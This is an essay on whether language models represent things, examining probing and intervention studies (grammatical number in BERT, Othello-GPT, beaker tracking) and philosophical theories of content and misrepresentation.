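Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophers' requirements into experiments that can be run on a language model. One of her hypothetical examples resembles our doctor sentence. GPT-3 is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asked who was unwell. It answers that the patient was, but when "he" replaces "she", it answers that the doctor was. We might explain this by saying that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male.

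To test such an explanation, Harding divides the network at some layer. The layers below turn the text into an activation state, and the layers above turn that state into an answer. She then sets two conditions:

- Information: across the inputs of a task, the states carry information about the property, such as the doctor's gender.
- Use: the later layers use that information to perform the task.

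She also requires that a state could get the property wrong, which raises the further question of what the state is about.

Researchers test the information condition with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the network's states. They label sentences, run them through the network without changing its weights, and train the probe to predict each label from the state. They then test the probe on new sentences. If it predicts their labels well, the states carry information about the property, as smoke carries information about fire in Goldstein and Levinstein's comparison.

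The probe's errors also tell us how much information there must be. If Z is the property and h is the state, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we see the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the correct labels, can't fall below H(Z | h) on a large enough test. Suppose half of the doctors are men, so that H(Z) is 1 bit, and the probe's loss is 0.2 bits. The states then carry at least 0.8 bits about the doctor's gender. They may carry more, since a better probe might have a lower loss.

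We have to intervene to test the use condition. Harding's test is to reduce the information that a state carries about the property, leave the rest of the state alone, and see whether the model gets worse at the task in the way we would expect. Suppose a model given "The man with the children" assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If we remove the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", it may have become worse at the task, but its predictions still reflect a singular subject, so we have disturbed something else.

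It is hard to change information about one property in a state without affecting the rest, because the same numbers can carry information about many properties. A change meant to remove information about whether the subject is singular or plural might also scramble information about which words belong together. Harding therefore recommends training probes for other properties as well, and checking that their outputs stay roughly the same after the change.

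Both conditions are relative to a task, so a state might count as representing gender when the model continues a story but not when it translates one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this for Harding's purposes but would avoid it in a general theory of representation. I think this relativity helps someone judging a single sentence about one model, because they have to say what they think the model uses the information for.

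### Turning singular into plural

Grammatical number is a good test case because everyone agrees on the right answers. "The author that the teachers admire" takes "is", even though the nearest noun is plural. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) studied this agreement in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in text. They left out the main verb and compared BERT's probabilities for "is" and "are". BERT gave the correct form the higher probability 91.7% of the time.

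At each layer, BERT has a list of 768 numbers for each word. Hao and Linzen collected 4,000 such lists for the subjects of sentences and trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its weights define a direction among the possible states. Moving a state along this direction changes the probe's answer, whereas moving it at right angles to the direction makes no difference. If b is the direction, scaled to length 1, then b·h measures how far the state h lies along it, and the intervention is

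h′ = h − α(b·h)b.

For example, suppose a state has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the direction is b = (1, 0), so b·h = 3. With α = 1 the state becomes (0, 1), which erases whatever the first number encoded. With α = 2 it becomes (−3, 1), which should encode the opposite. The second number doesn't change, so any information it carries remains.

One direction rarely captures all the information about number, so Hao and Linzen erased the first, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had up to eight directions. The effects were largest with eight directions and α = 5, which would turn our (3, 1) into (−12, 1). When they changed every word's state this way at the eighth layer, BERT got 84.6% of the verbs wrong. If the change had only damaged the information, BERT would have got about half of them right by chance. Because it did much worse than that, its later layers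 must have treated singular subjects as plural and plural ones as singular.

They also made the same change to words that are neither nouns nor verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Changing the same words along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by about 53. The eight directions for number therefore seem to carry little else that BERT needs.

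Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, erased number from BERT's states and found that its accuracy on verbs fell as they removed more of this information. They also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Accuracy barely fell when they erased the noun directions from the states at the verb's position, or the verb directions from those at the noun's position. These results serve as a control, because an intervention that simply damaged the network should have lowered accuracy in both cases. The different encodings also mean that "the model's representation of number" may refer to more than one thing.

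An intervention can easily miss information that the model uses. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. When Hao and Linzen changed only the subject's state in sentences like this, BERT still chose the right verb. At the top three layers, interventions using directions taken from the subject had no effect, because by then BERT was using the state at the position of the missing verb. When they trained their probes on that position and intervened there, BERT's accuracy fell to 7.6%. Someone who had stopped after the first attempt might have concluded that those layers don't use grammatical number. Hao and Linzen accept that their method can show that BERT uses a linear encoding but cannot rule this out.

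### Probes that do the work themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's states. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task that the network could not have learned. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the states of a language model called ELMo, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word from its state and memorising its tag, so any success comes from the probe's own learning.

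| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe does best on the real task by a small margin, but it does almost as well with random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence, although even this probe memorised a good deal. Comparing real tags with random ones can also change which part of a network looks most informative. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer scores higher than its second on the real task (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between real and random tags is larger at the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may do better on the real task only because the word the model is reading is easier to identify there.

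*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a pure memoriser does best on them. If we only want to know how much information the states carry, we should use the most accurate probe available, however it works. That seems right, but it shows how weak the information condition is. As Lasri and colleagues note, a language model's states plausibly carry as much information as the original sentence, since the model loses almost nothing in processing it. By that standard, the printed text of a story already carries the doctor's gender. People who ask what a network represents usually want to know what it has made easy to read, which is why they prefer simple probes.

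### Information that nothing uses

Even a well-controlled probe can find information that the network doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence had a singular subject, so telling singular from plural couldn't help with the task. Yet for one type of network, a probe could still identify whether a subject was singular or plural 78.81% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. When the training data contained both kinds of subject, the probe's accuracy was almost the same, at 79.53%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with, but some remained when Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead.

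More recent work has found the same gap in larger models. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied how Llama-2-7B completes "was born in 19" after a famous person's name. They trained probes to read the birth year from the model's state at the end of the name, then tested each probe's direction by swapping components between states. For example, they would take the state for someone born in the 1920s and replace its component along the direction with the one from someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its answer should move towards the 1980s.

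An ordinary linear probe fitted the birth years best but was the worst guide to what the model uses, because swapping along its direction brought the model's answer no closer to the new person's decade. The average squared distance between the two was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the years less well, but swapping along its direction reduced this figure to 7.1. That is close to the 6.4 that Emneby and colleagues got by searching directly for the direction with the greatest effect.

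The reason is visible in the formula for the weight w that a probe gives to one of the independent directions in which the states vary:

w = cov / (var + λ/n).

Here cov is the covariance between a state's position along that direction and the birth year, var is how much the states vary along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose direction A has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, while direction B has a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.0001. With no penalty, A gets a weight of 0.25 and B gets a weight of 1, so the probe points mostly along B, even though B's covariance with birth year is due to chance. Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 examples and their best penalty was 10,000, which makes λ/n equal to 1.25. With that penalty, A's weight falls only to 0.19, while B's falls to 0.00008.

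They fitted and scored the Llama probes on the same 8,000 people, so some of the ordinary probe's apparent success was overfitting that a test on new names would have revealed. But in a small artificial transformer, for which they used every possible short input, the ordinary probe also decoded almost perfectly and its direction had almost no effect on the output. Chance differences between samples can't explain that result.

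*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma-2-9B, using a method that breaks activation states down into simpler features. A probe for detecting whether statements are true relied on one set of features, while the model's answers were sensitive to a largely different set. Removing features that were important to both changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

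A model can also encode information that doesn't show up in a particular answer. According to *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), language models can encode which of two events causes the other even when their yes-or-no answers don't express it. Such a model would get too much credit from someone who looked only at its states, and possibly too little from someone who looked only at its answers.

### The Othello board

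The best-known attempt to find a network's internal representation of a situation used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, and one normally needs to know where each player's discs are to tell which moves are legal.

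Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares in the order of play. The network received no description of the rules or the board, and its only task was to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. On the games with the omitted opening move, mentioned earlier, the rate was 0.02%.

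They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, while probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time when applied to an untrained network, so what such probes can learn by themselves does not alone explain the low error.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers picked a disc and adjusted the network's states until the probe's output for that disc changed to the opposite colour. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, the intervention reduced the average number of errors, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. For altered boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the average fell from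 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained such a board, so it is hard to explain this result as memory of particular games.

The earlier linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled the discs in the wrong way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by whether it was black or white. Linear probes could then read the board almost perfectly, and they could change a disc's owner in the network's internal state just by adding a direction to it. This makes sense, because the network has to predict moves for both players in turn and the same rule applies to each. A probe may therefore fail because we have chosen different categories from the ones the network uses.

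So Othello-GPT meets the information and use conditions for the squares of the board. It is much less clear that it works out the board as a person who knows the rules of the game would. It seems to rely on a great many separate rules of thumb, which jylin04 and colleagues (2024) describe in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One might be that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then certain discs in that row now belong to the opponent. Such a rule is often right, but the model can apply it when it shouldn't.

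I don't think this shows that the board state was an illusion. The interventions tested how the later layers use the state, whereas the rules concern how the earlier layers produce it, and a state can guide behaviour even if a clumsy process produced it. The rules do undermine the inference from "it represents the board" to "it has grasped how discs change colour". In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), who all worked on the original study and one of whom also worked on the later linear probes, accept that the network has an internal model of the board that only partly explains its behaviour.

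### Beakers, chests and keys

An earlier study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), tested whether a model's states carry facts that a text implies but doesn't state. It used ordinary language, which has no equivalent of Othello's fixed rules and 64 squares. For example, if a chest in a story contains only a key and the next sentence is "You pick up the key", the chest is now empty.

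"Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models" tested two language models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. One consisted of people's instructions for pouring, draining and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and the other came from a text adventure game with rooms, doors and containers. The models were trained further on these texts, and a linear probe was then trained on their internal states to classify a statement such as "the second beaker has 3 green" as true, false or unknown at that point in the text. For a statement about a beaker, the probe's only input was the states for the words that introduced that beaker at the start of the text.

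With T5, the probe got every fact right for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects in the adventure game. A baseline that assumed nothing had changed since the beginning scored 74.1%, and one that used no language model scored 81.8%. The probe did worse on the beakers. It got 75.5% of them completely right, compared with 62.7% for the baseline that assumed no change, and it got all the beakers in a text right only 14.3% of the time. The models' internal states represented much of the situation, but often got some part of it wrong.

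Most of the ability came from the models' original training on general text. T5 without the further training scored 94.3% on the adventure game, while the best model that had only the further training scored 81.2%. This is some evidence that the models had already learned to keep track of objects by learning to predict ordinary text.

For the intervention, Li, Nye and Andreas used one text that described emptying the first beaker and another that described emptying the second. They replaced the internal states for the second beaker's description in the first text with the corresponding states from the second text. A model that uses these states should then treat both beakers as empty and avoid instructions that need liquid from either. The models' instructions became more consistent with both beakers being empty, a situation that neither text described.

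A 2025 successor, *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* by Prakash and colleagues, used a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The researchers gave it short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and one may not have seen what the other did. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. They then asked the model what one of the characters thought was in a container. By swapping parts of the model's states between stories, they found that the model tags each character, container and drink with its place in the order of the story, then uses the tags to look up the drink when asked.

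This model seems to compute part of the answer only when it is asked a question. A probe that looked for "the cup contains coffee" in the state for the word "cup" might therefore find little, even though the model had all the information it needed to answer. We shouldn't expect every model that follows a story to keep an up-to-date list of facts about each object, even though the beaker results might suggest that.

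### Could we find an algorithm in anything?

All of this evidence depends on how the researchers chose to map numbers in a network to facts about a board or a beaker. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that if we may choose any mapping, every ordinary object implements every simple computation. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's atoms never stop moving, so the rock also goes through a series of slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define "A" as "r₁ or r₃" and "B" as "r₂ or r₄", then the rock has run the program.

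The usual reply is that Putnam's definition, which requires only that a computer pass through the right states once, leaves out a condition. The computer must also be such that it would have done something else if its input or earlier state had been different. Interventions seem to address this condition, since they show what a network does when we change its state. If swapping a piece of the state always has the effect that swapping a variable in the algorithm would have, it is natural to conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

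*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't enough if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. One task in the paper is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the same order the second time. To test whether a network uses the algorithm, the researchers train a reversible mapping that turns the network's state into a new list of numbers, part of which is supposed to hold the variable. They replace that part with its value from another sentence, reverse the mapping, let the network finish, and check whether it gives the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

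They prove that, under a few assumptions, some mapping will pass this test perfectly for any algorithm and any network that both solve the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different states and that, at each layer, every output can be produced by some state. If every sentence leaves a unique state, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input sentence from that state and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. It can then choose a state that makes the remaining layers give the required answer. The mapping is then running the algorithm itself, just as Hewitt and Liang's large probe had learned the tags itself.

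The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also found mappings that worked for networks that couldn't. Using an eight-layer network as the mapping, they reached 100% accuracy on the sentences about Juana and Kristi with language models that had random weights. They also succeeded with two small trained models that never learned to do the task. On a yes-or-no task about whether pairs of numbers match, they reached over 80% accuracy with an untrained network. They measured these scores on examples that they hadn't used to train the mapping, so it hadn't merely memorised its training set.

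One remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the experiment with the names, these came close to perfect accuracy only when the model had finished training and could do the task. But the definition of an algorithm doesn't require linearity, and good evidence shows that networks encode some things in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because simple mappings may miss an algorithm the model uses, complicated ones can find an algorithm it doesn't use, and we have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

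One reason to start with linear mappings is that each unit in a network begins by adding up weighted inputs, so the next layer can easily use information along a direction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theory that the architecture itself makes information readable in this way. Harding treats linearity as a reasonable but defeasible assumption about how later layers read a state, and recommends using the smallest probe that works. We can also apply any method to the same network before training for comparison. Sutter and colleagues found that progressively simpler mappings were enough as training went on, so the complexity a mapping needs is informative even if there is no sharp limit on how much is acceptable.

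The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose uses restrictions of this sort. Let w be a situation in the world, α(w) the text that it gives rise to, and f₁ the network's earlier layers. The network contains a model of the world if there are simple functions g and φ such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

The function φ on the right computes some feature of the situation directly, such as whether a reviewer liked a product, and g on the left computes the same feature from the network's state. We have to decide which functions count as simple before looking for them. In practice, the two sides need only agree approximately.

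This still allows some trivial cases, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if an equally simple function couldn't read the feature straight from the input. This is stricter than it sounds, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of countries and capitals. A linear probe that finds geography in a language model may therefore be finding something that was already in the data. A model is "emergent" only if an equally simple function couldn't recover the feature from the output. If a network's task is to label reviews as positive or negative, we shouldn't be surprised that one of its states carries that information. The model is "causal" if changing it predictably changes some aspect of the output, and "local" if all this holds only for some kinds of input. They suspect that local models are the most we can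 hope to find in general-purpose systems.

One example of a causal model comes from 2017, when researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote positive text when the researchers held this unit at one value and negative text when they held it at another. They hadn't trained the network to judge reviews, so the unit is more interesting than a similar one in a review classifier would be. But the unit alone doesn't determine which character comes next.

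A rock fails these conditions because no simple function chosen in advance will recover a program from the states of its atoms. The governor meets them, because the angle of its arms is a simple function of the engine's speed, and the valve stops responding if we hold the arms still. The conditions therefore deal with Putnam's worry about arbitrary mappings, but they don't identify the special job that Ramsey says a representation must do.

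For the doctor sentence, the "learned" condition rules out stories that already contain "his" or "Robert", since a list of masculine words could find the doctor's gender in the text. A better story might mention only that the doctor was the one son in a family with five daughters, while other stories use "son" and "daughters" for other people. Suppose a linear probe can still identify which doctors are men, but a probe on the untrained model can't. We then replace the part of the state that the probe reads with the same part from a story about a woman. If the model now writes "she" instead of "he" and uses a woman's name, but leaves the plot alone, the state carries information about the doctor's gender and the model uses it.

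## Deciding whether a state can be wrong, and about what

Suppose a state in a model reads "male" for certain doctors, and changing it changes what the model writes about them. We then give the model a new story about a surgeon. The state reads "male" and the model writes "he", but two paragraphs later the surgeon turns out to be a woman. Whether the state was wrong about her depends on what it means. The natural answer is "male", which makes it wrong, but if it reads "male" for every surgeon, we could also say that it means "a man or a surgeon", which makes it right. Probes and interventions can't decide between these descriptions, because both fit everything the state responds to and everything it does. We need to know the state's content, meaning what it is about and what would make it correct.

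### Flies and bees

Philosophers usually introduce the disjunction problem with a frog. Certain nerve cells in the frog fire when a fly passes, and the frog shoots out its tongue. Occasionally a bee sets them off instead. Millière and Buckner point out that if a state is about whatever reliably causes it, the frog's state is about "fly or bee". The frog is therefore not mistaken when it responds to a bee. If a speck of dirt also sets off the cells, the state is about dirt too, and the frog is still never mistaken.

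Measuring the correlation more carefully makes the problem worse. Suppose we observe the frog at 1,000 moments. A fly is present at 90 of them, a bee at 10 and neither at the other 900, and the cells fire whenever either is present. The cells carry about 0.47 bits of information about whether there is a fly or a bee, but only 0.39 bits about whether there is a fly. If a state were about whatever it carries the most information about, the cells' firing would be about "fly or bee" rather than "fly".

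The possibility of error matters because it separates a representation from an ordinary effect. Smoke carries information about fire, but when the smoke comes from a machine, the person who shouts "Fire!" has made a mistake and the smoke has not.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about research into the insides of networks, describes how the problem could mislead researchers. An image network might have a state that responds to horses and sometimes to a cow at night. Researchers looking for a state that is active when, and only when, there is a horse would conclude that this state stands for a mixture of things. But it might stand for horses and be wrong about the cow. Similarly, if a probe for "male" disagrees with our labels in 5% of stories, we can't tell from that figure whether the state is sometimes wrong or we have misdescribed what it is about.

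*Representation in large language models* drops the requirement that a representation be capable of error, partly because accuracy isn't always needed for success, or enough for it. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right works as well as a perfect one for a driver who stays on the highways. Another driver might have an accurate map but line it up the wrong way round and get lost every time, so error doesn't always explain failure. But we can call the first map mostly wrong only because we already know that it is a map of Toronto, and we have no such knowledge about the surgeon state.

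### What a history of selection adds

The most influential way to explain how a state can be wrong is to appeal to what it is supposed to do. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), the dominant theory of biological function defines a trait's function by its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts still exist. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't explain why they exist. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it. A state that has the function of carrying information about flies can fail in the same way, and misrepresentation is a failure of this kind.

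Fred Dretske first tried to explain content through information alone, and later added function to deal with error. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that learning can give a state the job of controlling some movement because of what the state indicates. A bird that gets sick after eating a poisonous butterfly learns to avoid others with the same markings. The brain state that responds to the markings makes the bird turn away, and it got this job because butterflies with those markings were poisonous. The state is wrong when it is triggered by a harmless species with the same markings.

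In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan looks at whatever uses the state and asks what had to be true for that user to do its job in the way that explains why it survived. The frog's tongue and stomach use the signal from its nerve cells, and swallowing helped the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed food. On Millikan's account, the signal is therefore about food, and it is false when a speck of dirt triggers it. Karen Neander also appeals to selection, but she thinks the signal is about small, dark, moving things, since those are what the cells evolved to detect. On her account, a frog that responds to a drifting speck of dirt has made no mistake. Agreeing on the frog's evolutionary history therefore doesn't settle when the frog is wrong.

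In Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a system has a "task function" if it robustly brings about some result and does so because evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilised that behaviour. A state's content is the information that helps to explain how the system performs this task. Harding finds this account easier to apply to a trained network than to an animal, because we know what quantity the training optimised.

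In a network, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights during training, selects which states persist. A state tends to persist if the weights that produce it keep the error down. Suppose the training text contains 100 stories about surgeons, of which 80 continue with "he" and 20 with "she". A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 50% has an error of 1 bit per story. If a state that indicates "male" for every surgeon raises the probability of "he" to 80%, the error falls to 0.32 bits in the stories about men but rises to 2.32 bits in those about women. The average is 0.72 bits, so training will favour the state.

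All of the benefit comes from the 80 stories about men, so the state survived because those surgeons were men, despite the 20 who weren't. That gives us a reason to say its function is to track men, and that it is wrong about the other 20, even though it responds to every surgeon. A state can often be wrong and still be useful. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of detecting predators, where many false alarms are better than one fatal miss.

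This calculation doesn't completely settle the state's content. In the same 80 stories, the text also went on to call the surgeon "he", and this explains the benefit just as well. The state might be about the surgeon or only about the coming words. Harding also notes that most models go through several stages of training with different objectives. The first stage might give a state one function and a later stage another.

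If history fixes content, two identical networks can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. It would produce the same text, but they hold that its states would not be about anything in the world, because nothing had selected them to carry information. Even brief further training could start to give the states functions. I find it hard to accept that the two networks differ in content if we want content to explain what a network does now, since both do the same things for the same physical reasons. Defenders can reply that two identical pieces of paper may also differ in whether they are genuine banknotes.

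Cameron Buckner has instead proposed a forward-looking theory, on which a state is about whatever it tends to indicate better as a result of the system's own error correction. The theory suits a network during training. Its implications are less clear once the developers stop updating the weights, because the model may then have no process that would correct the state.

### Gauges and maps

A fuel gauge can be wrong for a simpler reason. Its maker intended the needle to show how much fuel is in the tank, so a needle stuck at "full" is wrong when the tank is empty, and we don't need a theory of evolution to explain why. The arms of Watt's governor can stick in the same way.

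Developers can also set a standard of correctness for a network's outputs. If the developers of an image classifier intend the label "cat" for cats, the label is wrong when the picture shows a raccoon. But gradient descent produced the network's internal states, and the developers may not know that a particular state exists. They can't have intended it to stand for whiskers or anything else. At most, a state gets a function from its contribution to the task they chose, and that function depends on the history of training.

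Another reason to hesitate before appealing to a designer's intentions is that they are themselves representations, so philosophers can't use them to explain how minds represent anything. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* compares a model's false statement to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which is false only because of how people use its words. An engineer who wants to repair the classifier can still rely on the designer's intentions, because the repair doesn't require explaining where representation comes from.

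Requiring a history of training may not be much more demanding. Replying to a 2026 post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their paper, Wojciech Kryszak objected that people also tune an ordinary feedback controller, such as the one in a heating system, until its internal states guide it successfully. The objection is fair, but it is less damaging than it looks, because Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of a model's states have content, and they deny that this amounts to having a mind or understanding language. They could accept that the controller's states also have some very simple content.

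A third possible source of content is the kind of correspondence found in maps. The distances and directions between points on a map match those between places in a city, and relations among a system's internal states can similarly match relations among other things. Such correspondences are as easy to find as the one by which Putnam's rock runs a program, so Shea and others require the system to exploit the correspondence, meaning that the system's success depends on it. Othello-GPT seems to meet this requirement, because changing a square in its internal board changes which moves it predicts.

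*Representation in large language models* describes a less artificial case, an experiment by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the codes and names were paired at random. Then they changed every pairing but preserved the relations between the colours, as if rotating a colour wheel under its labels. The model was very unlikely to have seen these pairings before, yet it scored 36%. It had apparently learned how the colours are arranged and used the examples to work out the rotation.

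The rotated wheel also shows why structure alone doesn't fix content. The same arrangement fits the real colours and the rotated ones, so something else has to determine which colour a point in it stands for, and in this experiment the sixty examples did. Structure alone doesn't determine what counts as a mistake either. A map with one street in the wrong place is an accurate map of some possible city, and it is wrong only because it is a map of Toronto. Shea therefore combines structure with function. For a trained network, this means asking which correspondences helped reduce the error during training, as well as which ones we can find afterwards.

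### Correcting the verb

If we have a standard, we can try to trace a particular error. Millière and Buckner describe a test for this. In their hypothetical case, a model is given a singular subject, such as "The key to the cabinets", and continues with "are" instead of "is". One explanation is that it represented the subject as plural.

Suppose a probe for grammatical number reads "plural" from the model's state. We then shift the state towards "singular", much as Hao and Linzen did with BERT, and let the model finish the sentence. If it now writes "is", we have some evidence that the state was wrong about the subject and that this caused the wrong verb.

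The correction alone would show much less, because later layers use this state, and pushing it towards "singular" may produce "is" even when the original problem was elsewhere. The probe's reading before the change helps locate the error. If the probe had read "singular" and the model still wrote "are", we would suspect a later layer or another state. We should also repeat the test on many sentences, to see whether the probe reads "plural" much more often when the model gets the verb wrong than when it gets it right.

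Harding gives an invented example of how such a test could be useful. A version of BERT trained to judge grammar rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. The rejection alone doesn't show that the researcher is right, since BERT might have rejected the sentence for another reason. But if a probe reads "verb" at "waltzes", and changing the state to "noun" makes BERT accept the sentence, the suggestion becomes much more plausible. Harding adds that such an error can occur without a fault in the layers that produced the state, which may be working as they did in training but on a kind of sentence that was rare there.

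The test doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because its results fit more than one description of what the state means. If the state means "plural subject", it was wrong about "The key to the cabinets", and we corrected it. But it could instead mean "plural subject, or singular subject followed by a plural noun". In that case the state was correct, since "The key to the cabinets" has a singular subject followed by a plural noun. We then replaced a correct state with an incorrect one, and the model happened to write the right word. The probe would give the same reading under either description, and the same intervention would still change the verb.

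We prefer the first description because English requires "is" here and we take the model's task to be choosing the right verb. That standard came from us or from a theory of the model's function, not from the experiment. Millière and Buckner therefore treat the test as a way of finding errors once we have a standard. They cite Chalmers, who similarly regards the requirement that a state be able to misrepresent more as a condition any good theory of content has to meet than as a principle that determines content.

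Whether a prediction is wrong can depend on the standard chosen. People also write "The key to the cabinets are", and a model learns from text that contains such mistakes. If its task is to match its training text, and that text happened to contain "are" more often than "is" after phrases like this, then "are" would be the right prediction even though it is ungrammatical.

A commenter on the online dialogue proposes a standard for error that doesn't depend on a state's history. Mistaking a cow for a horse at night is an error if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what we will see when we turn on a flashlight. Someone who confidently expects a horse has made a mistake, but someone who thinks a horse and a cow are equally likely has not. This standard would apply naturally to a language model, which is always making predictions. If the state reads "male" and the story continues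 with "her husband", the model will have given those words too low a probability. But the model's predictions are about text, so the standard lets the state be wrong about the rest of the story, but not yet about a real surgeon.

### The text or the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states can be about anything beyond language. Their question comes from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which he illustrated with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position.

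They reply that text carries information about the world, because people wrote it in response to the world. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but our thoughts are still about uranium. A model can receive and pass on information in the same way. It is harder to show that its states have the function of carrying such information, because the immediate task in the first stage of training is only to predict the next token.

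Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, think that the states of a purely pre-trained model are supposed to help it fit its training data, and are defective only when they do that badly. They grant, for the sake of argument, that these states represent the world, but representing something falsely isn't always a defect. If someone who isn't a chef imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant, nothing has gone wrong. If they believed it, the belief would be defective just because it was false.

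This holds even if the network has learned a detailed model of the world. Hofweber and colleagues point out that an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world might sometimes be the most efficient way to predict the text. Such a picture would do what it was supposed to do despite being false. For instance, if most of the training text repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a state that encoded the myth would help the network predict the text better than one that encoded the truth.

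Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that next-token prediction can sometimes select for tracking the world. Because there are far more descriptions than situations, it can be more efficient for a network to track the situation than to memorise the descriptions, and training favours efficient solutions. They think this happened in Othello-GPT, whose internal board helped it predict legal moves. But they make the claim only for limited domains, and Othello is especially favourable because every transcript followed the rules. A state that tracked the board would always match one that tracked what the transcripts implied about the board. In text about the Great Wall, tracking the world and tracking what the text implies would give different results, and there I think Hofweber and colleagues are right about a model trained only to predict such text.

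The two sides agree more about later training. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a simple case in which judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable. It preserves states because they help the model give true answers, so those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. They can have this function even if the model still makes things up, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that rewarding truthfulness can make truth part of a state's standard. They think this might also happen in a model that receives images from a camera, or in one whose developers deliberately chose true text to train it on, but not in one whose training text merely happened to be true.

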